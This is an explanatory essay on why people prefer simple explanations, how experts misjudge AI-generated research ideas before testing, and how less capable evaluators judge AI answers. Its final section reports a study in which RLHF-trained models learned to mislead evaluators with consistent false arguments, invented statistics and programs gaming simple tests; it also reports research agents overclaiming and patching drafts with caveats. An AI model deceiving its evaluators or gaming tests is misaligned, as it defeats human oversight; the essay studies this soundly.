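As an explanation for thunder, "Thor is angry" is supposed to seem simple because listeners already know what anger is. Psychologists have studied the preference for simple explanations mostly by asking volunteers to diagnose invented diseases in fictional aliens. The volunteers have no prior knowledge of these diseases, and the experimenter decides how common each one is, so she can calculate which diagnosis is more probable and compare it with the one they choose.

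### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. When asked for the most satisfying explanation of Treda's symptoms, 96 per cent of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome over the combination of the other two.

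That may have been good reasoning. If each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and having one doesn't affect the chance of having another, only about three aliens will have both Morad's disease and a Humel infection. In her next experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how common each disease was. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 aliens, but the numbers for the other two diseases varied across eight conditions, with 18 students in each.

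In one condition, Morad's disease affected 250 aliens and the Humel infection 220. The chance of having both is

(250 / 750) × (220 / 750) ≈ 0.098,

or about 73 aliens out of 750. Both diagnoses guarantee the symptoms, so by Bayes' rule the odds depend only on how common the causes are. They are 73 to 50, or roughly 3 to 2, in favour of two diseases. Even so, 61 per cent of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome.

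The table shows results for five of the eight conditions. The last column is from a later experiment, in which 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the totals.

| Aliens expected to have both other diseases | Odds, Tritchet's against both | Chose Tritchet's after reading totals | Chose Tritchet's after watching slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
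| 56 | 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 73 | 2 to 3 | 61% | Not tested |
| 100 | 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 504 | 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo notes in her review *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* that most students chose two diseases over one only when the two-disease diagnosis was ten times as likely. To measure this bias, she compared the students with an imaginary group in which the share choosing each diagnosis equals its probability. The students chose as that group would if the odds of the single disease were about four times their true value (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For example, when the true odds of the single disease were 1 to 2, multiplying by four gives 2 to 1, which matches the 67 per cent of students who chose it.

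The factor of four is a group result and may not describe any individual. Eighteen people who each lean moderately towards one disease could produce the same percentage as a mixture of people who ignore the numbers and people who calculate with them. The comparison is also lenient, since a student who only wanted the more probable diagnosis would have chosen two diseases even at 56 aliens against 50.

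Inability to do the arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the bias. On the next page, 69 per cent of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and whether a student solved it had almost no correlation with their diagnosis. About half of all the students said they had chosen the more probable explanation, but some of them had not.

Lombrozo then gave 48 more students the condition with odds of 2 to 3. She told some of them that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and the share choosing Tritchet's syndrome fell to 17 per cent. She didn't give the others that figure, but asked them for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. Of these, 46 per cent chose Tritchet's, which was not significantly lower than the earlier 61 per cent. She concluded that people rely on simplicity when they can't easily see the probabilities.

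### Which causes people count

Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. She might have insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, or depression might have caused both. The second explanation involves three causes instead of two, but only the depression is left unexplained. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Pacer and Lombrozo called an unexplained cause a root and tested whether people count all the causes or only the roots.

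The researchers gave invented diseases the same pattern, and 83 per cent of participants chose the explanation with three causes and one root. In a second pattern, one disease caused the symptoms and might itself have been caused by another disease. Both explanations then had one root, and 44 per cent of participants chose the one with more causes, which is close to an even split. People who wanted as few causes as possible would have chosen the other explanation in both cases. The experiment had only 36 participants, after the researchers excluded nearly half of their recruits for failing comprehension questions.

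A larger experiment with 291 participants added information about frequency. Each participant saw 120 aliens, with boxes showing which diseases each one had. In one condition, 36 aliens had developed two diseases separately, and 18 had developed them from a common root. The odds were therefore 2 to 1 against the common root, but 69 per cent chose it. When both explanations had one root, people's choices followed the frequencies.

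Few participants mentioned simplicity when explaining their choice. Of the 11 who did so when the number of roots differed, eight had chosen the explanation with more roots and fewer causes in total. The sample is small, but people may use the word "simple" for explanations with fewer causes, even though most of them prefer explanations with fewer roots.

In another experiment with 117 participants, Pacer and Lombrozo varied how reliably the root produced its effects. In the strong condition, 18 of the 19 aliens with the root disease developed the other two diseases. In the weak condition, only 18 of 39 did. The root explanation was half as likely as the alternative in every condition, but people chose it more often when the root was a reliable cause. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value roots because they are useful for prediction and treatment. For example, treating depression may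 improve a patient's sleep and appetite at once. This usefulness is a good reason to look for a common root, but it doesn't make one more likely in a particular patient.

### How choosing an explanation changes memory

After making their diagnosis, the students who watched slides also estimated how common each disease was. Tritchet's syndrome had appeared in about 7 per cent of the aliens. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who chose Tritchet's estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while the others estimated 8 per cent. When two diseases were ten times as likely, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent. Students who chose Tritchet's when the evidence supported it, or nearly did, did not overestimate its frequency in this way, and their estimates for the other two diseases were no worse than anyone else's.

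These students may have chosen Tritchet's because they had already misremembered the slides. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo asked some participants to estimate the frequencies before hearing about Treda or her symptoms, and asked others to explain her symptoms first. They measured how much each person overestimated the number of aliens that supported the common root, compared with the number that supported separate causes.

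People who chose the common root made larger errors of this kind if they explained first. Explaining first widened the gap between them and people who chose separate causes by about 27 aliens out of 120 when the evidence was evenly balanced, and by about 13 when the odds were 3 to 1 against the root. The order made no clear difference when the evidence favoured the root. Choosing a poorly supported explanation therefore seems to distort people's memory of the evidence, which makes it harder for them to discover the mistake by thinking back.

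### Everyday explanations with more causes

The psychologist Jeffrey Zemla and three colleagues found the opposite preference in 2017. They collected 24 answers to eight questions about history, law, public health and social policy from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Each of 235 participants read one answer and rated its quality, complexity and other features on seven-point scales.

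Answers that people rated as more complex also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. The researchers then drew a diagram of the causes in each answer and counted the roots. The number of roots had a correlation of 0.64 with the quality rating, although Pacer and Lombrozo had found that people prefer explanations with fewer roots. Longer and better-written answers also got higher ratings, so this result doesn't establish that people liked the extra causes themselves.

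Zemla's group wrote two explanations for each of six facts, then joined them to make a third. One fact was that China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. The first explanation mentioned exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families. The second said that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. Of 90 participants, 75 gave the combined explanations a higher average rating than the separate ones. For three of the six facts, the combined explanation scored significantly higher than the better of its two parts, and it never scored significantly lower. However, the combined explanations were also longer and more detailed, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of adding causes.

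The two kinds of experiment gave people different tasks. Treda's doctor must decide which diseases Treda has, and either diagnosis would fully account for the symptoms. Readers of an everyday explanation may take its causes as given and ask whether they are enough to produce the effect. If so, adding another cause usually makes the explanation seem more adequate.

Suppose high rent closes 60 per cent of shops that face it, and a new competitor closes 50 per cent. If the two act independently, they close 80 per cent of shops that face both, because 0.4 × 0.5 leaves 20 per cent open. A shopkeeper who knows she had both problems explains her failure better by mentioning both, but an outsider may not know whether she had either. If each problem independently affects 30 per cent of shops, then out of 1,000 shops, 126 close with high rent alone and 72 close with both. The outsider should therefore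 consider high rent alone more probable than both together.

Zemla and his colleagues similarly suggest that their participants assumed the stated causes were real. One explanation attributed China's population growth partly to a falling death rate, when the death rate had in fact risen slightly since the policy began. Nobody asked participants to check the causes, so their high ratings for everyday explanations don't show that they had identified the true causes.

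The pattern of causes also matters in invented cases. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple explanation most strongly when choosing whether one cause or two explained two independent effects, as with Treda. The preference was modest when two causes had to work together to produce one effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation.

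A preference for simplicity can also be more reasonable when more of a mechanism is hidden. *Paradoxical parsimony* combines Bayes' rule with a method that generates possible mechanisms as short programs. In its simulations, simpler explanations deserved more support as the number of hidden variables rose, and people's judgements followed the same pattern. One likely reason is that hidden variables greatly increase the number of complicated explanations that could be true. If each variable may or may not affect each of the others, three variables allow 64 patterns of influence and five allow more than a million, so any one complicated explanation has many alternatives.

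### Simplicity as a cue to probability

Lombrozo inferred her factor of four, which looks like a prior probability, from people's choices. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked people to estimate probabilities directly. In the first of two studies, 233 American adults read three cases like Treda's, without figures for how common the diseases were. Some rated how probable each diagnosis was, and others how satisfying it was, on 100-point scales. Everyone then estimated how common each disease or pair of diseases was, and how likely it was to cause the symptoms.

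The single disease scored about 36 points higher than the pair of diseases. People also thought it was more common (33 per cent against 23) and more likely to cause the symptoms (81 per cent against 66). These estimates accounted for only part of the preference, since the single disease still scored about 27 points higher after Vrantsidis and Lombrozo adjusted for them.

In the second study, another 233 adults each received estimates of how common the diseases were from one participant in the first study, so they did not have to guess. With these estimates, the advantage of the single disease changed.

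| What people rated | Advantage when they estimated the numbers | Advantage when they received the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27.6 points | 13.3 points |
| Satisfaction | 27.7 points | 23.7 points |

These figures are adjusted for the estimates or the numbers supplied. Supplying the numbers halved the effect of simplicity on ratings of probability but did not significantly change its effect on satisfaction. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people use simplicity as a shortcut when a probability is hard to calculate, and also like simple explanations for some other reason, possibly their beauty or ease of processing.

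In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil found that people preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical events than for social ones, according to Vrantsidis and Lombrozo. If social events usually do have more causes, people are sensibly adjusting how they use simplicity as a shortcut. But neither study tested whether using simplicity made people's estimates more accurate.

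People may also overlook what a simple diagnosis leaves out. Vrantsidis, quoted in Neuroscience News, advises people to consider absent or unmentioned causes. In the condition with 250 cases of Morad's disease and 220 Humel infections, only about 24 of the 50 aliens with Tritchet's syndrome would have neither of the other diseases, while about 68 aliens would have both of the others without Tritchet's. If "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" means that she has nothing else, the odds against it are nearly 3 to 1 instead of 3 to 2. Lombrozo used the lower odds because her students understood the diagnosis as not ruling out the other diseases.

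### When the preference disappears

A later preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, questions whether people in these experiments were responding to the number of causes at all. Its studies found no bias towards simplicity in people's estimates of how common the causes were, and found that people made mathematical errors that favoured the complex explanation.

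This could have happened in the 2022 study, where people estimated that 33 per cent of aliens had the single disease and 23 per cent had the pair. If each disease in the pair also affected 33 per cent of aliens, independently of the other, only 11 per cent would have both. The estimate of 23 per cent would then be about twice as high as it should be, even though it looks like a preference for the simple explanation because it is lower than 33. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo did not ask about each disease in the pair separately, so nobody can tell whether participants made this mistake.

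The preprint did sometimes find a bias towards simplicity when people estimated the probability of an explanation after learning the symptoms. The bias disappeared when the researchers worded the complex explanation more accessibly, or after people had seen several similar cases. Because the number of causes stayed the same, the preprint suggests that people had been responding to cognitive ease.

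Some older results fit this account. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologist David Lagnado, 20 graduate students in computer science each judged several versions of a medical case with different probabilities, and nearly always chose the explanation the probabilities favored. Lombrozo thought this was partly because the repetition made the purpose of the experiment obvious. When adults tried a task designed for children aged four to six, with clearer numbers and a simpler mechanism, the preference for simpler explanations also disappeared, though the children still showed it.

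Lombrozo's final experiment can also be interpreted in two ways. She told students that 73 aliens had both diseases, which gave them the probability they needed but also let them easily picture those patients as a single group. Either effect could explain the change from 61 to 17 per cent.

Pacer and Lombrozo's results are harder to explain by cognitive ease. Most of their participants chose the explanation with three causes over the one with two. The explanation with three causes was slightly shorter, at 20 words to 23. But in the second pattern, where both explanations had one root, the one with more causes was also three words shorter, and people split about evenly. An explanation in which everything follows from one disease may be easier to remember than one with two separate starting points, but Pacer and Lombrozo did not measure this. To tell whether people prefer fewer roots or easier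 processing, researchers would have to make the explanation with more roots easier to process and see which one people chose.

### Explanatory virtues as parts of a calculation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, offer a more favourable view of these preferences. They argue that explanatory virtues correspond to terms in Bayes' rule. If E is an explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the facts, then apart from a constant,

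log P(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + context.

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation E predicts each fact xᵢ separately, and is the sum of log P(xᵢ | E). Co-explanation is the log of the ratio of P(x | E) to the product of the separate probabilities P(xᵢ | E). It is positive when E makes the facts more likely together than they would be if they were independent. Theoretical values, including simplicity, don't depend on the data. Context covers background knowledge.

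Suppose one explanation for a patient's symptoms is a single infection that causes both a fever and a rash in half of cases and neither in the other half. A rival explanation is two unrelated infections, one causing a fever in half of cases and the other causing a rash in half. Both explanations give each symptom a probability of 1/2, so they have the same descriptiveness. But the single infection gives the two symptoms together a probability of 1/2, while the pair of infections gives them 1/4. The single infection's co-explanation is therefore higher by log₂ 2, or one bit, which doubles its odds. Lombrozo's factor of four for simplicity would add another two bits.

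Wojtowicz and DeDeo think people reason badly when they give one term too much weight. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may value co-explanation too highly compared with simplicity. Suppose an official account gives each of five odd facts an independent probability of 1 in 10, while a conspiracy would make all five certain. The facts are then 100,000 times as probable under the conspiracy. But if the conspiracy needs 20 people to keep a secret, and each independently has an even chance of doing so, the probability that all 20 stay silent is about 1 in a million. Including this makes the official account about 10 times as probable as the conspiracy, other things being equal.

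The result depends heavily on the estimated chance that each conspirator stays silent. If that chance is 90 per cent, all 20 stay silent about 12 per cent of the time, and the odds favour the conspiracy by about 12,000 to 1. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that some conspiracy theories are true, but warn that a theory can look simple because one hidden group explains everything, while the plot and the cover-up require more and more details.

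A preference for simplicity could be part of good Bayesian reasoning, but people don't seem to weigh the terms as a Bayesian would. In the second Vrantsidis and Lombrozo study, the numbers given to participants already included everything simplicity could contribute to the prior probability. A careful Bayesian would have given simplicity no further weight, but participants still rated the simple explanation about 13 points more probable.

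### Whether a feeling of understanding is a sign of truth

If ease makes an explanation satisfying, satisfaction may be a poor guide to whether it is true. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued this in his 2002 paper *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*. He attributed the feeling of understanding partly to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem to have been predictable once people know it, and to overconfidence, which makes people think they know more than they do. Both can make a false explanation feel right, and scientists have often felt they understood something through a theory that turned out to be wrong. Trout concluded that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

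Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, replied in 2004 that Trout had confused the feeling of understanding with the ability to use a theory. Someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see, without calculating, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. Scientists need this skill to build explanations, and others can test whether they have it.

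De Regt's distinction between the feeling of understanding and the skill of using a theory is a good defence of understanding as part of science, but it doesn't make the feeling more trustworthy. The skill doesn't guarantee that a theory is true either. Le Verrier used a sound theory of gravity to work out how the planet Vulcan would affect Mercury's orbit, although Vulcan didn't exist.

If the preprint is right about cognitive ease, whoever words an explanation can influence how simple it seems without changing its causes or its probability. A doctor can make two diseases sound like a strange coincidence or a familiar combination, and an AI system can word its answers in ways that sway the people evaluating them. A judge comparing two explanations can test whether she is responding to the wording. She can have someone make the awkward explanation as clear as possible and the fluent one clumsier,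 keeping every cause and number, and see whether her preference changes.

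## AI research ideas rated by experts before and after being tried

The psychologists who invented Treda's diseases could calculate which diagnosis was more probable. Researchers have to try a new idea to find out whether it works. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took proposals that experts had already rated, paid other researchers to carry them out, and had experts rate the results. Each proposal explained why its method should work, so the study compares how plausible that explanation looked with what happened when researchers tried the method.

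Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, wrote 24 of the 43 proposals, and human researchers wrote the other 19. The experts who judged the model's ideas knew their field at least as well as it did. They had the concepts they needed and lacked only the results of the experiments. The study therefore tests how well experts judge plausibility in their own subject, not whether people can oversee a system that knows more than they do.

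### How the study worked

The proposals came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, 49 in all, wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others. Expert reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the AI rated its ideas as significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

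For the new study, Si and colleagues asked each researcher for preferred topics and then assigned an anonymous idea from those topics at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers had three months and could change experimental details, such as the choice of data, but not the method itself. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, and each submitted their code and a short paper after an average of 103 hours of work. One dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 left for personal reasons.

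Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, four or five for each, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Change | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
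| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by about 1.0 for novelty, 1.8 for excitement, 1.9 for effectiveness and 2.0 overall. Scores for the human ideas fell by 0.6 overall and hardly changed on the other measures. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant on all four measures.

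The human ideas also ended up with higher scores than the AI ideas, but this reversal is much less certain. The gap of 0.66 in effectiveness is significant if every review counts as a separate data point (p = 0.01, one-sided test) but not if each idea counts once (p = 0.27, two-sided test). The second method is safer because reviewers of the same project are reacting to the same experiments, so a single bad result can produce five low scores. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 on the review form means rejection by a major AI conference.

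Comparing each idea's scores before and after it was tried gives a clearer result because the calculation adds the AI ideas' early lead in effectiveness, 1.17 points, to their later deficit of 0.66. Si and colleagues say the comparison is clearer because it removes differences in quality between ideas, but that can't be the main reason, since an idea's score on paper was nearly unrelated to its later score.

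The correlations between the two sets of scores are a better guide to expert judgement than the averages. For human ideas, reviewers expected an average effectiveness of 4.83, and the average after the ideas were tried was 4.78. But the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was only 0.02, so reviewers could not tell which human ideas would succeed. For AI ideas the correlation was 0.17. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to be less exciting once tried, with a correlation of −0.32.

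### What the experiments revealed

One AI idea, Differential Confidence Mapping, addressed language models' overconfidence in wrong answers. It proposed showing a model two questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the third-largest city in France?", and asking which it was more confident of answering correctly. Thousands of comparisons would form a map of the model's confidence, which a program could use to correct the model's confidence on new questions. The reasoning is easy to follow, and reviewers gave the proposal 5.3 overall.

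The researcher who carried out the idea compared the map with a standard correction that adjusts only two numbers. At the map's best setting, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the standard correction. The map was better than the other methods at choosing which answers to withhold, but this advantage disappeared at a slightly different setting. Reviewers raised the idea's novelty score from 6.0 to 6.3, but its overall score fell to 2.3.

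Another AI idea, Conceptual Pivot Prompting, was meant to reduce social bias by adding anti-stereotype analogies to a model's instructions. It scored 6.0 overall before it was tried, although one reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and warned that the method might not work at all. In one test of stereotyping, every model became less biased with some of the analogies. In a second test, where models predicted people's professions from their biographies, some analogies made most of the models more biased. Adding several analogies at once pushed GPT-4o past neutrality, and its answers favored the opposite of each stereotype. The overall score fell to 4.0 after the experiments.

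Reviewers could also be too pessimistic. A human researcher proposed making a language model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model would sort the questions, others would answer or deflect them, and another would check the replies. Reviewers gave the proposal an expected effectiveness score of only 4.0. In the experiment, accuracy on dangerous biology questions fell from 71 to 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61 to 58 per cent. The effectiveness score rose to 7.0.

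Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by topic and found that reviewers of finished projects paid far more attention to experimental design, comparisons with existing methods and actual performance than reviewers of proposals did. Many reviewers of the proposals had assumed the ideas would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Some of the early excitement scores may therefore have meant only that an idea would be exciting if it worked, which a failed experiment doesn't contradict. The effectiveness scores can't be defended this way, because reviewers were asked what they expected to happen.

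### Other explanations for the fall

Changes the researchers made while carrying out the ideas do not seem to fully explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell. They made about three changes to each idea in both groups, and reviewers judged the two groups almost equally faithful to the original proposals (6.4 for AI ideas and 6.5 for human ones). In six AI ideas but no human ones, the researchers replaced the proposed human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. Reviewers had liked the human judges in at least one of these proposals and later criticised their absence. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the remaining AI ideas still fell by 1.9 for effectiveness.

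The people working on AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group. That might have hurt the results, although reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality.

Disagreement among reviewers is a more serious problem for the correlations. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process.

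If half of the variation in each reviewer's score is personal opinion, and two reviewers rate an idea on paper and four rate the finished project, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.37. The sample is also small, with only 24 AI ideas, so a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The experts may therefore have had some ability to pick good ideas that the study was too small to detect. But random disagreement among reviewers affects the scores of both AI and human ideas, so it doesn't explain why the scores of the AI ideas fell so much further.

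That difference could have arisen because the AI proposals were easier to read or promised more than the human ones, but the study did not measure cognitive ease. All the ideas were also about prompting, which is easy to test, so the result may not hold for other kinds of research.

### Predicting which idea will work

Judges can prefer untested ideas even when both versions come from the same project. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. A judge who read only the text, without knowing which version had been carried out, preferred the untested one in ten of the pairs. Some of the rewrites might have been better, but the judge had no experimental results to show it.

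Language models did no better at first. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two ideas to a model and asked which would score higher on a set of standard tests. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed no better than random guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which models picked the better of two options more often than chance.

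Records of past experiments seem to help models predict how AI research ideas will turn out. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. This could improve its rankings more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also uses past results, training small models on 11,488 pairs of ideas in which tests showed which idea did better. Training on experts' ratings of proposals would instead reward a model for favoring ideas that look good before they are tested.

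The newest models may already choose experiments better than experts do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts machine-learning problems to solve by proposing one experiment after another. Claude Opus 4.8 coded and ran everyone's experiments, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached the same score with less than half the computing time on average.

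This skill differs from rating a proposal on paper because the model sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next and can abandon an idea that fails. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, measurable results. Opus 5.5 may count as a more capable system on such problems, but people can check its work independently with scores on hidden test data, without having to find its reasoning plausible.

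### AI agents' finished research

Most research questions have no such score. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Researchers who had written the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

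The agents' first hypotheses had impressed the same authors, who found them reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested the hypotheses badly, so these failures are weaker evidence against them than the failures in Si and colleagues' study. The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The second agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Under Dellsén's formula for failed searches, a search this hasty would carry little weight.

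The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the second project with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, though this agent did find real data. None of these studies uses a newer model to repeat Si and colleagues' comparison, so it is unknown whether experts would still overrate ideas from current systems.

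Before the project began, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict what the agents would do. The median collaborator gave a paper a 30 per cent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem themselves.

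The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later did, but they listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

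## AI answers and debates judged by less capable evaluators

The reviewers who overrated AI research ideas knew their field at least as well as the model that wrote the proposals, but someone who asks an AI system why her wall has cracked usually knows less about buildings than the system does. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a version of this problem with human experts. A layperson has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, with no trustworthy opinions of her own on the subject and no time to become an expert.

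### Which of two experts to believe

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts. Some of them are much weaker when the experts are AI systems that learned from similar data.

| Evidence | From two human experts | From two similar AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | Some help, if one can answer objections and the other can't | Little, since both can write a fluent answer to almost any objection |
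| Agreement from other experts | Strong, if the others reached their view independently | Little, if the others learned from the same data |
| Ratings and credentials | Useful, if the people who award them are competent | Test scores, useful if the tests resemble her question |
| Interests and biases | Useful, if only one expert stands to gain | Little, if both have the same bias |
| Track record | Perhaps the best evidence | Still the best evidence, where answers later become visible |

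She can't check what an expert says about clay soils, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman thought she could reasonably infer that the first knows more. This is an inference to the best explanation of the experts' performance, not of the crack. He warned against relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. An AI system can reply within a second whether or not it has a good answer.

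Goldman used Bayes' rule to show why the number of experts who agree proves little by itself. Suppose an AI system is right four times in five about whether a house's foundations are sinking. If it answers that they are, the odds that they are sinking rise fourfold. If a second system agrees, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the odds rise fourfold again, to 16 times the original. A copy of the first system would have agreed whether or not the answer was right, so its agreement adds nothing. Most pairs of systems fall somewhere in between. If the second agrees with the first 95 per cent of the time when the first is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

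*SLMJury* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time. The best jury of three was only slightly more accurate, at 89.61 per cent, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

Human experts can also share biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A layperson who hears from only one side's experts learns little from how many of them agree.

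A track record is better evidence because anyone may later be able to check answers that only experts can work out today. In Goldman's example, an ordinary person can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. The homeowner can ask both systems whether the crack will be longer by spring, mark its end with a pencil and wait. One correct prediction could be luck, so she would want many. Even then, a good record on questions like this is weaker evidence about questions whose answers she can never check.

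Some philosophers doubt that this kind of evidence helps laypeople much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling the question themselves, but argues that judging the experts won't reliably give them a better-justified belief either.

### Training on human approval

Many AI systems share a bias that comes from how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

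The ratings depend on what the evaluators believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle.

Approval can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and evaluators approve 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60 per cent. If training raises its accuracy to 60 per cent, approval rises to 66 per cent. If training instead makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve half of them, approval rises to 70 per cent. Training on approval rewards both changes, and will tend to produce whichever is easier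 to learn.

### The 2024 experiment and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. One small language model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The team hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

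The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers and once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. Training barely improved the correctness of the models' outputs in any of the three settings. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed.

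| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. This was not for lack of effort, as those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training and ran slightly more tests. Before training, the model's false arguments often contradicted themselves, which made them easy to catch. After training, they were more consistent and included invented statistics that people found convincing. Wrong programs also became harder to read. One passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8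 per cent of the full set.

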